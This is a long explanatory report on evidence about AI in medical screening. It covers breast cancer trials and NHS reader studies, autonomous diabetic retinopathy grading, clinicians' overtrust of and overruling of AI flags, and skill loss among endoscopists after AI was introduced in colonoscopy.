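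This calculation assumes that radiologists would respond to each wrong suggestion in the same way if wrong suggestions were rarer, which may not be true. Radiologists who see the AI make several obvious mistakes in an hour have reason to become suspicious, but they may stop checking if they have seen none for months. People might therefore accept a larger share of a better system's errors, even though it would make fewer of them.

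The experiments also contain far too many cancers. In the set Taib and colleagues used, 40 of the 60 women had cancer, compared with about four in every 1,000 in a North American screening population. This matters because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. They may stop looking sooner or become more willing to dismiss a doubtful shape. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard, warned in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that letting software remove half of the screening images would hardly help. Even if none of the removed images contained cancer, the rate among the rest would only double, to about eight in 1,000.

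The problem is worse for cancers that the AI misses. In the earlier screening example, a radiologist who carefully searched every image the software had not flagged would find at most one cancer in about 900 women. People search worst when there is rarely anything to find, so laboratory experiments probably understate how many of these cancers radiologists miss in practice. The experiments may not understate how many of those misses the AI causes, because radiologists reading alone also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare.

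No patient's health depended on the answers in any of these experiments. *Do as AI say* (2021), which reports an earlier experiment where physicians received advice through a website, acknowledges that such a tool cannot fully capture the risk of a real decision. The experiment also left out the conversations with colleagues in which a doctor might discover a mistake. Higher stakes and a colleague's opinion could make doctors more careful. But clinics are busy, and the pathology experts relied more on AI when short of time, so it is hard to say whether overtrust would be more or less common in practice.

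Participants in the image-reading experiments could examine the mammogram or tissue image themselves, and many had already shown that they could judge it correctly without help. The nurse in the diabetes clinic cannot read a retinal photograph, so she has no correct answer of her own to abandon. Unless something else about the patient worries her, she will repeat every mistake the software makes, so an experiment of this kind would measure little beyond the software's error rate.

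## Trials of AI in place of a second reader in cancer screening

To find out whether using AI in screening helps or harms women, researchers have to follow patients until cancers missed at screening have had time to appear.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Most other countries with screening programmes use double reading, in which two people judge the same image. If they disagree, a third person or a panel arbitrates, and some centres arbitrate every proposed recall even when both readers agree. Double reading takes a lot of staff time, which is scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%. The second opinion is also not always independent. In four of the five British National Health Service (NHS) screening services studied in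 *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second reader could see what the first had decided.

AI can enter this process in several ways. It can replace the second reader, with people arbitrating when it disagrees with the first. It can triage the images beforehand, so that one person reads those with a low risk score and two people read the rest. It can mark suspicious areas for the reader to examine. It can also act as a safety net, prompting a reader to look again at an image she has cleared if it scores that image as highly suspicious. A programme can combine these roles.

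Whether a reader sees the AI's output before she decides affects which mistakes people are likely to make. If she sees it, she may take an unmarked image as reassurance, as readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues seem to have done. If the AI is the second reader, its output cannot sway the first reader because she does not see it. Only the arbiters do, and they may accept a false alarm or dismiss a correct alarm.

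### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and it also marked the images. Because a human read every scan, the trial did not test whether AI can clear women by itself.

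| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had set out to show only non-inferiority, which their protocol defined as an increase of no more than 20%, or about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. The trial succeeded because the upper end of the interval, 18%, is just inside that limit, but it does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

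Sensitivity improved by more than chance would easily explain. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it can rise when screening finds more cancers even if the number of interval cancers falls only slightly. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while about 82 and 93 appeared as interval cancers. AI-supported screening found nearly 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding those early may help. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to treatment she didn't need.

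The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. For example, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group. Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively, and the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

In some of the 82 women, a radiologist might have noticed the tumour if the software had not given the image a low score or left it unmarked. Such cases cannot be identified from the trial, because nobody knows how the same radiologist would have read the image without AI. But if overtrust caused many misses, the AI must have prevented nearly as many, or the interval cancer rate would have risen by more than is consistent with the trial's results.

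### Studies in Stockholm and Germany

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower et al., 2023) describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, which tested AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, and radiologists then discussed every examination that any of the three had flagged. This allowed the researchers to work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

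One radiologist and the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, 246 for the AI alone, and 269 for both radiologists and the AI together. Even the figure for the AI alone depends on human judgment, because radiologists decided which of the AI's flags justified a recall.

The comparison is unusually precise because every combination was tested on the same women. But two people still read each woman's images, so the study could not show whether a radiologist reads differently when she is the only person who will look at most of the images. The main result also did not cover interval cancers.

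*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that is much larger but harder to interpret. The programme kept both human readers and gave them software that labelled some examinations as normal and acted as a safety net for others. Among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and they did not recall more women.

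The radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, however, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments missed. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious, though the other reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway. PRAIM is good evidence that AI can help two people find more cancers, but it provides little evidence about what happens if the AI replaces one of them.

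A separate British evaluation of a system called Mia found that AI could increase detection by 10.4% compared with human readers alone, according to Pickover's *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (2026). The sponsored Times Higher Education page *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that the company behind Mia took part in the evaluation.

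### Google's system compared with NHS readers

Kelly and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, compared a Google AI system with the original readers of 115,973 women's mammograms, mostly from 2016. They counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, which includes interval cancers and those found at the next NHS screening three years later. Many of these tumours were probably too small to see on the original mammogram, so even an excellent reader would miss a large share. The first human reader recalled 43.7% of the women with cancer, and the AI flagged 54.1%.

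Based on the study's figures, the AI flagged about five more healthy women than the first reader did for each additional woman with cancer it flagged. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is more than five times as bad as a false alarm would therefore prefer the AI.

For women attending their first screening, the AI did better than the first reader and did not have this drawback. It flagged 7.1% of these women, compared with the 11.8% the first reader recalled, and found about as many cancers or slightly more. One likely reason is that human readers normally compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI does not use. At a first screening there are none, so the readers lose that advantage.

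The AI flagged 25.0% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it marked the tumour itself in only 58.1% of those flagged cases, so it located about 15% of the interval cancers. If the mark is in the wrong place, further tests might still find the tumour, or they might show only that the marked area is harmless and leave the woman falsely reassured.

Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI and counted the women with cancer whom at least one of the two readers would have flagged. The human-AI pair flagged 231 women whom both human readers had missed, and missed 40 whom the human pair had flagged. Most of the cancers in both groups were of the more dangerous kinds. Detection rose by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at the others. Patients would benefit from these gains only if the arbiters accepted the AI's correct flags.

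### What the arbiters did with the AI's flags

Warren and colleagues tested this with the same AI system and the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. They first recreated the original process from the decisions the two readers had made years earlier, then created a version in which the AI's decision replaced the second reader's.

Next, they applied each centre's rules for arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall. This produced 8,732 cases. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced NHS readers judged these cases afresh. Each pair looked at the mammogram and any earlier ones. They then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the areas the AI had marked. The pair decided together whether the woman needed further tests.

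The table shows the share of women with cancer whom at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and the share still recalled afterwards. The last row gives the share of healthy women cleared.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers originally found at screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
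| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women (44,879) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The first row favours the human readers because it contains only cancers that they had found. The interval cancers are a better test of whether AI can catch what people miss. Before arbitration, a human and the AI together had flagged 44 of the 136 women with these cancers, while two humans had flagged 21. After arbitration, 12 of the 44 and eight of the 21 remained flagged. The arbiters had removed most of the AI's false alarms, but also most of its advantage in finding cancers early.

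Altogether, the arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. Eighty of these were interval cancers or cancers found at the next round. The researchers knew the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the AI had not marked the tumour correctly, so the arbiters may have been right that the marked area was harmless, and these cases may not show underreliance. In the other 48, the AI had correctly marked at least one tumour, though in 20 of these it had also marked other areas, which made the correct mark easier to dismiss.

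The arbiters also correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 healthy women, or about 25 for every woman with cancer whose flag they dismissed. Accepting every flag would have sent all of these healthy women for tests to find at most 93 more cancers. Overruling the AI did more good than harm unless a missed cancer is more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Some people may think it is, especially if the cancer is aggressive, but many of these tumours were small enough for the next screening to catch.

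Still, a better way to tell the two groups apart could have saved some of the 93. The AI showed the arbiters no confidence score or explanation for its marks. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study. Afterwards, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options.

Earlier mammograms may also have contributed to the arbiters' mistakes. About three quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. The arbiters said the earlier images had affected their decision in roughly two thirds of the cases where they had them. The software could not compare old and new images, so the arbiters had a sensible reason to overrule it when a spot hadn't changed in three years. Such spots are usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer may also look unchanged.

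Final sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. The AI was therefore non-inferior by the study's margin of five percentage points, but it did not lead to earlier detection. Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would cut reading time by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, if each arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. The reduction would have been larger without the increase in arbitrations, from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements.

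The study could not test how the first reader would behave if she knew that software would check every image after her, because she had made her decisions years earlier. She might read less carefully, or more carefully because no other person would look at most of the images. The arbiters knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* acknowledges that the system's performance still has to be confirmed in prospective clinical practice.

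### Losing the second human opinion

Unlike a human second reader, the AI in these studies could not compare new images with old ones or explain to the arbiters what looked suspicious. It also could not process about one examination in eleven, for instance because the woman had breast implants or the examination had more than the standard four images. A centre that adopted it would still need two human readers for those women.

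A weakness in an AI system affects far more women than a weakness in one human reader. The arbiters in the NHS study each read an average of 6,000 examinations a year. If one of them tends to miss a type of tumour, only the women whose examinations that arbiter reads are at risk, and the other reader may catch the tumour. If every centre used the same AI, its weakness would affect the whole programme, which screens about 2.1 million women a year.

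Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24 without letting its output affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using images from about 2016, and the centres had since changed some of their equipment. At the two services that ran the sites, the system flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system then flagged 6.7% and 10%.

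They noticed this distribution shift because a surge in flags is immediately visible. If the new equipment had instead made the software miss more tumours, they might not have noticed for years. Screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in this part of the study, too few to reveal a moderate drop in sensitivity, and nobody could yet know about the interval cancers.

Replacing the second reader also has substantial benefits. The AI and the first reader make different mistakes, which is why together they flagged so many cancers that two humans had missed. At most of the NHS services, the AI would also be more independent than the human second reader, because it is not given the first reader's decision. In the London test, it typically produced a result within 18 minutes of the scan, while the first human reading took about two days. Radiologists could spend the time saved on patients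 who need a diagnosis or treatment, but not if they have to spend it on arbitration.

### The EDITH trial and the British position

EDITH, a British trial, will compare two of these uses of AI directly with double reading. It plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the researchers will randomly assign each clinic day to one of three methods:

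- Two people read each mammogram, as they do now.
- One person reads the mammogram, and then the AI checks it for cancers she may have missed.
- The AI sorts the images first. One person reads those it scores as low-risk, two people read the high-risk ones, and those with a very high score always go to arbitration.

Humans will arbitrate in both AI groups. The readers in the third group will know the AI's assessment before they decide, so they will be more exposed to false reassurance than the first reader in the second group. Because the trial randomises both methods, it may show whether this matters in practice. The researchers also plan to study how performance varies with readers' experience and the time they have spent on the task.

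In the trial, an AI method counts as better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and as acceptable on false alarms if it leads to no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Enrolment is due to continue until late 2028. The final analysis will come after the women have been followed for more than three years or until a second screening round, so results on missed cancers are unlikely before about 2032.

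EDITH started later than planned. The Department of Health and Social Care announced it in February 2025 in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI systems would go into use that April. Recruitment had begun by 23 November 2026, the date of the announcement in CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. Cambridge is the first of the 30 sites, and the trial will use four systems, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The University of Warwick's leaflet for patients, *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), describes the AI as being as accurate as a human expert, a more modest claim than "superhuman".

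The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, has not recommended AI for reading mammograms. Its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) concluded that more evidence was needed, and the committee's page on adult screening still gives that conclusion. The committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warned that adopting the wrong systems could make screening more harmful. The committee later helped to set up EDITH, which began recruiting five years after the evidence summary was published.

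In March 2026 the health minister Baroness Merron told Parliament that the government had not completed a formal assessment. But the same answer (Merron 2026, *Breast Cancer*) described using two radiologists as the previous practice and said that an AI assistant can now make a preliminary check for one radiologist to verify. That does not match the programme's rules. Kelly and colleagues say that the NHS requires two human readers, and NHS England confirmed in its announcement of EDITH that two specialists still check each examination.

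Even a successful trial would not solve the immediate staffing problem. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists expects over 20% of breast radiologists to retire by 2030 and says that the EDITH trial will not be a quick fix, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*.

### Other cancers

There is less evidence on replacing a human reader in screening for other cancers. In lung screening, radiologists use software to find and measure small growths on CT scans, but they still read the scans themselves. In colonoscopy, randomised trials have tested software that marks possible polyps on live video while a doctor performs the examination, but this software does not replace a second reader.

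Cervical screening in Britain is at an earlier stage. Laboratory staff examine cells under a microscope, and software could analyse the cells only if the laboratory first scanned the slides. According to *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026), the screening committee's work plan for 2026–27 includes a review of digital slides.

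## Retinal screening in which software grades without a human reader

In the breast screening trials, at least one person looked at every woman's images. In some clinics and national programmes that screen for diabetic eye disease, software grades photographs of the retina, and a patient it clears may go home without anyone having looked at the photographs.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels from high blood sugar. It begins with tiny bulges that may leak, usually without affecting sight. Later, vessels become blocked, and the eye may enter a stage called proliferative retinopathy, in which it grows fragile new vessels that bleed and can detach the retina. Damage near the centre of the retina, called maculopathy, can blur vision at any stage. Treatment works best before symptoms appear, so programmes screen people who have none.

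Screening for diabetic retinopathy suits automation because the signs are visible in an ordinary colour photograph and graders use a fixed scale. The work is also mostly repetitive, since only about a third of people with diabetes in the UK have any retinopathy. In other countries, human graders may not be available. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* notes that about 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, while most eye specialists practise in rich ones.

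In England, a grader looks at each patient's photographs. A second grader checks those with signs of disease and a random 10% of those the first called normal, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026). Most of the normal photographs therefore have only one human reader, whereas breast screening uses two. If software replaced the first grader, no person would see most of the normal photographs.

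### The trial of IDx-DR

In 2018, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, became the first AI system that American regulators authorised to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The evidence came from a trial funded by the manufacturer and described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). To keep the company from influencing the results, an outside firm locked the software and held the data until the trial ended.

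The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. After a four-hour course, staff who had never photographed an eye took two pictures of each eye. The software reported whether it had detected "more than mild" retinopathy, or that the images were too poor to judge. Macular swelling also counted as more than mild disease.

For the reference standard, expert photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as the pictures the software graded, and a scan measuring its thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre graded the pictures by majority vote, without seeing the software's result.

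Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 and missed 25, a sensitivity of about 87%. Its specificity was 90.7%, adjusted because the researchers had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. About one in 23 of the people it cleared had more than mild disease, though that share would be lower in a clinic where fewer patients were ill. It detected all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy and 47 of the 51 with sight-threatening disease.

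An almost identical version of the software had achieved 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, where experts determined the correct answers from the same photographs the software graded. The test therefore could not count disease that neither the experts nor the software could see. In the trial, the experts had better pictures and could see disease that the software's photographs did not show clearly.

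Abràmoff and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, eye specialists' direct examinations of patients detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading scale. Those studies involved other patients, and the trial didn't test specialists alongside the software, so the trial doesn't establish that IDx-DR is superhuman. The committee's 2026 review lists two later comparisons in which IDx-DR was at least as sensitive as human graders but less specific.

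The software could not grade the images of 33 people, or 4% of those with a reference result. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease. If a clinic refers everyone in this group, 183 of the 208 people with disease will reach a specialist, compared with 173 if it sends the group home.

### Software as a filter in Scotland

Scotland and Portugal began using software to rule out retinopathy before human grading in 2011, according to *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*. The Scottish program, iGradingM, passes on photographs that it cannot grade or that seem to show retinopathy. Up to three levels of human graders then decide what happens to the patient.

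*Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that iGradingM has a sensitivity of 97.8% for disease that needs referral, but a specificity of only 41.2%. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened need referral, the software would miss about two of them, correctly clear 371 of the others and send 529 healthy or mildly affected people to the graders. So many false alarms would be terrible if the software made the final decision, but here they only take up graders' time, and the software still removes more than a third of the graders' work. Its few misses are more serious because no human is likely to correct them.

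### Eight systems tested on the same London patients

England has not adopted automated grading, but the most informative comparison of commercial systems comes from there. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight of these systems on stored photographs from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. None of the systems had been trained on these photographs.

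The researchers had invited 25 manufacturers, of which eight took part. The makers of IDx-DR, Google's system, the Scottish software and Singapore's SELENA+ were among those that did not. Some manufacturers may have stayed away because they feared poor results, so the tested software may be better than average.

The table counts a system as flagging a patient if it reported any retinopathy or could not assess the images. "Referable" disease includes maculopathy and the two more severe stages of retinopathy.

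| System | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative retinopathy flagged | Patients without retinopathy flagged | All visits sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
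| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

AI grading systems differ too much to be trusted or distrusted as a group. MONA would spare human graders from reviewing 77% of visits but miss about 3,900 of the 24,479 cases of referable disease. EyeArt would spare them about half and miss about 440. Most of the cases that the less sensitive systems missed were maculopathy with otherwise mild retinopathy, and many such patients need closer monitoring rather than immediate treatment. Among 18,887 patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed between five and 24 who needed urgent referral.

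Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as first graders on the more severe stages, but this depends on what counts as a detection. First graders classified 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and every system flagged at least that share. However, a system was counted as flagging a case if it reported any retinopathy or failed to read the image. If graders are also counted as detecting a case when they noted any retinopathy, their figure rises to 98.4%, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceed it.

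The reference standard also favours the human graders, because it was the final human grade. When a first grader called an eye normal and nobody checked, that grade was counted as correct. The comparison supports the claim that the best systems match first graders at finding severe disease, but not that they surpass the whole human process.

### Differences between ethnic and age groups

For the more severe stages of retinopathy, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between patient groups. The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi flagged 91.0% of cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, and Retmarker flagged 87.6% and 80.3%. EyeArt was slightly more sensitive in Black patients (98.5%) than in White patients (97.8%).

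False alarm rates also varied by race. EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease, compared with 35.8% of White patients. DRISTi showed the opposite pattern, flagging 37.8% of Black patients and 54.4% of White patients without referable disease. A system that flags more people in one group will usually find more disease there as well, so DRISTi may in effect apply a higher threshold for flagging Black patients. An audit of missed disease alone would overlook the unnecessary work and worry that EyeArt's extra false alarms could cause.

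Age made an even bigger difference for some systems. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was 90.2% in patients under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Human graders also did worse with older patients, whose cataracts and small pupils often spoil the photographs.

### The position in England in 2026

The committee's review concludes that some systems are sensitive enough, and identifies EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC as comparable to human graders across age and ethnic groups. It recommends testing suitable systems in working NHS services. Nobody has yet compared the final grades from the full English process with and without software as the first grader. The review also found no recent British study of cost-effectiveness and no study of whether patients keep their sight.

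How the remaining graders would react to the extra false alarms is unknown. In the breast screening study by Warren and colleagues, arbiters removed most of the AI's false alarms but also dismissed many of its correct flags. Retinal graders might also dismiss correct flags if the software sent them a long run of healthy eyes.

The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) confirmed in May that the committee did not recommend automated grading in the programme. The committee asked for comments on the new review by 3 August, before updating its recommendation.

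### What checks remain after a negative result

The most important remaining check is the next screening. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a patient whom the software wrongly clears may be screened again before losing any sight. A system with 87% sensitivity misses 13 of every 100 cases. If its errors at the two screenings were independent, it would miss only about two of the 100 both times. But the software may well miss the same faint damage again for the same reason, and then the second screening adds little protection.

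The English rules could make repeated errors more harmful. Patients are screened again a year after one negative result, but two years after two in a row. If software took over the first grading under these rules, a patient with disease who received two wrong negatives would wait two years for the next screening instead of one. Repeat screening also helps only those who attend. In England, about 68% of those invited attended in 2020–21, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend.

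An image-quality check rejects photographs that the software cannot grade. In the IDx-DR trial, staff could try three times, then widen the pupils with drops and try three more times. Nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops. In Thailand, poor image quality and conditions in the clinics limited the use of Google's system. Newer equipment may reduce this problem. In a press release, *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026), the manufacturer AEYE Health says that an operator with an hour's training got results for 245 of 256 patients without drops.

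When the software refuses to grade a poor-quality image, the patient is protected only if someone follows up. A strict quality check can create so many referrals that the clinic loses the benefit of automation. Loosening the check gives more patients a result but lets through images in which disease is harder to see. Even a perfect check would not catch the software's mistakes on clear photographs.

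Programmes can also have humans regrade a random sample of the negatives. The English proposal would keep the 10% sample, and the review suggests a larger one at first. On the London figures, EyeArt cleared about 104,000 visits, including roughly 12 with proliferative retinopathy, and a 10% sample would contain only about one of those 12. Sampling can reveal that a system has become much worse, for example after a software update, but it does little for the patients the software misses.

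A simple eyesight test can catch some of the disease that software misses, because it uses information that is not in the photographs. When Rudnicka and colleagues also flagged anyone with visual acuity of 6/12 or worse, sensitivity for referable disease rose from a range of 84–99% to 87–99%. The test cannot help patients whose disease has not yet affected their sight.

The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. This is fairer to a nurse who cannot judge the image, and it gives the manufacturer a financial reason to reduce errors. But it provides no way to detect an error. A patient who loses sight three years after screening may never learn that the disease was visible in the photograph.

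### Eye disease the software was not built to find

A photograph taken to screen for diabetic retinopathy can also show signs of other diseases. In the IDx-DR trial, expert readers noted an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. The software did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with this sign have glaucoma, so roughly two of the six may have had it. Another 26 people had deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, and the software did not flag 13 of them.

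None of these 19 results was necessarily an error at the software's intended task. Someone with glaucoma and no retinopathy counts as a correct negative, which raises the measured specificity. A system could therefore achieve perfect sensitivity and specificity in such a trial and still give negative results to people who are going blind from something else. A negative result doesn't rule out diabetic eye disease either, because people with mild retinopathy also receive one. A nurse who tells a patient that his eyes are healthy because the result was negative is overtrusting the software.

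In England, when the first human grader notices an eye disease other than diabetic retinopathy, the image goes straight to a senior grader, who decides whether to refer the patient. If software cleared the patient instead, nobody would have the chance to notice the other disease unless the image fell into the 10% sample. The London study measured how well the software found diabetic retinopathy, so its main results don't show how often this would matter.

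Abràmoff and colleagues reply that good evidence supports screening for retinopathy, but not for glaucoma or macular degeneration. Finding more disease does not necessarily help patients, and adding detectors would also add false alarms. At 95% specificity, a glaucoma detector would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 healthy people, all of whom would then need to be examined.

How much a patient loses also depends on what the software replaces. If it replaces a full examination by an eye specialist, the patient loses a chance to have other diseases found. A patient who would otherwise have had no examination may benefit greatly, and loses nothing unless he ignores later symptoms because of a negative result. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison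 group to attend specialist follow-up. A clinic whose patients rarely see a specialist would be wrong to refuse the software because it cannot detect glaucoma.

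## Evidence on skill loss and on who can still audit a specialist system

Rechecking a sample of the eyes that software has cleared works only if someone can still read a retinal photograph without help. If software does most of the reading, graders get less practice and new graders may never become good at it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem among people who supervised automated industrial plants.

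A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the remaining tasks, mostly monitoring the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Practised operators who change a setting by hand make a few well-timed adjustments and bring the process smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost this skill. When she takes over, she cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or her own clumsy correction. She also usually takes over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

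Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves only by running it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Even an operator who keeps her skills may be unable to check the computer. It may weigh more factors than she can, and faster, so she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called checking the computer an "impossible task", and suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely get to practise.

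*Ironies of Automation* makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Doctors who use AI also differ from plant operators in that many still do the whole examination themselves. Most of the direct evidence on whether these doctors' skills fade comes from colonoscopy.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations in the three months before AI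 was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

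However, the study had no control group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI exposure, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the rate. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a large American study that did have a comparison group. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at veterans' hospitals that installed AI, and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. A general improvement in colonoscopy would have raised both rates. But the American study looked at the benefit of having AI, not at how doctors perform without it.

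Conditions in Poland changed in an important way when the country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have been more hurried, but nobody recorded how long they spent looking, and they may not have been busier overall because they had stopped doing screening examinations.

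Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk. They also acknowledge that the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. This would be expected if those centres had started with a lucky few months.

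Results from the days with AI make the fall harder to interpret. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, more than on AI-free days but less than before they had AI. Randomised trials suggest that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. If it helped at all in Poland, something else must have lowered the rate, such as healthier patients or doctors searching less carefully even with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because using it on some days could have made the doctors worse on the comparison days without it.

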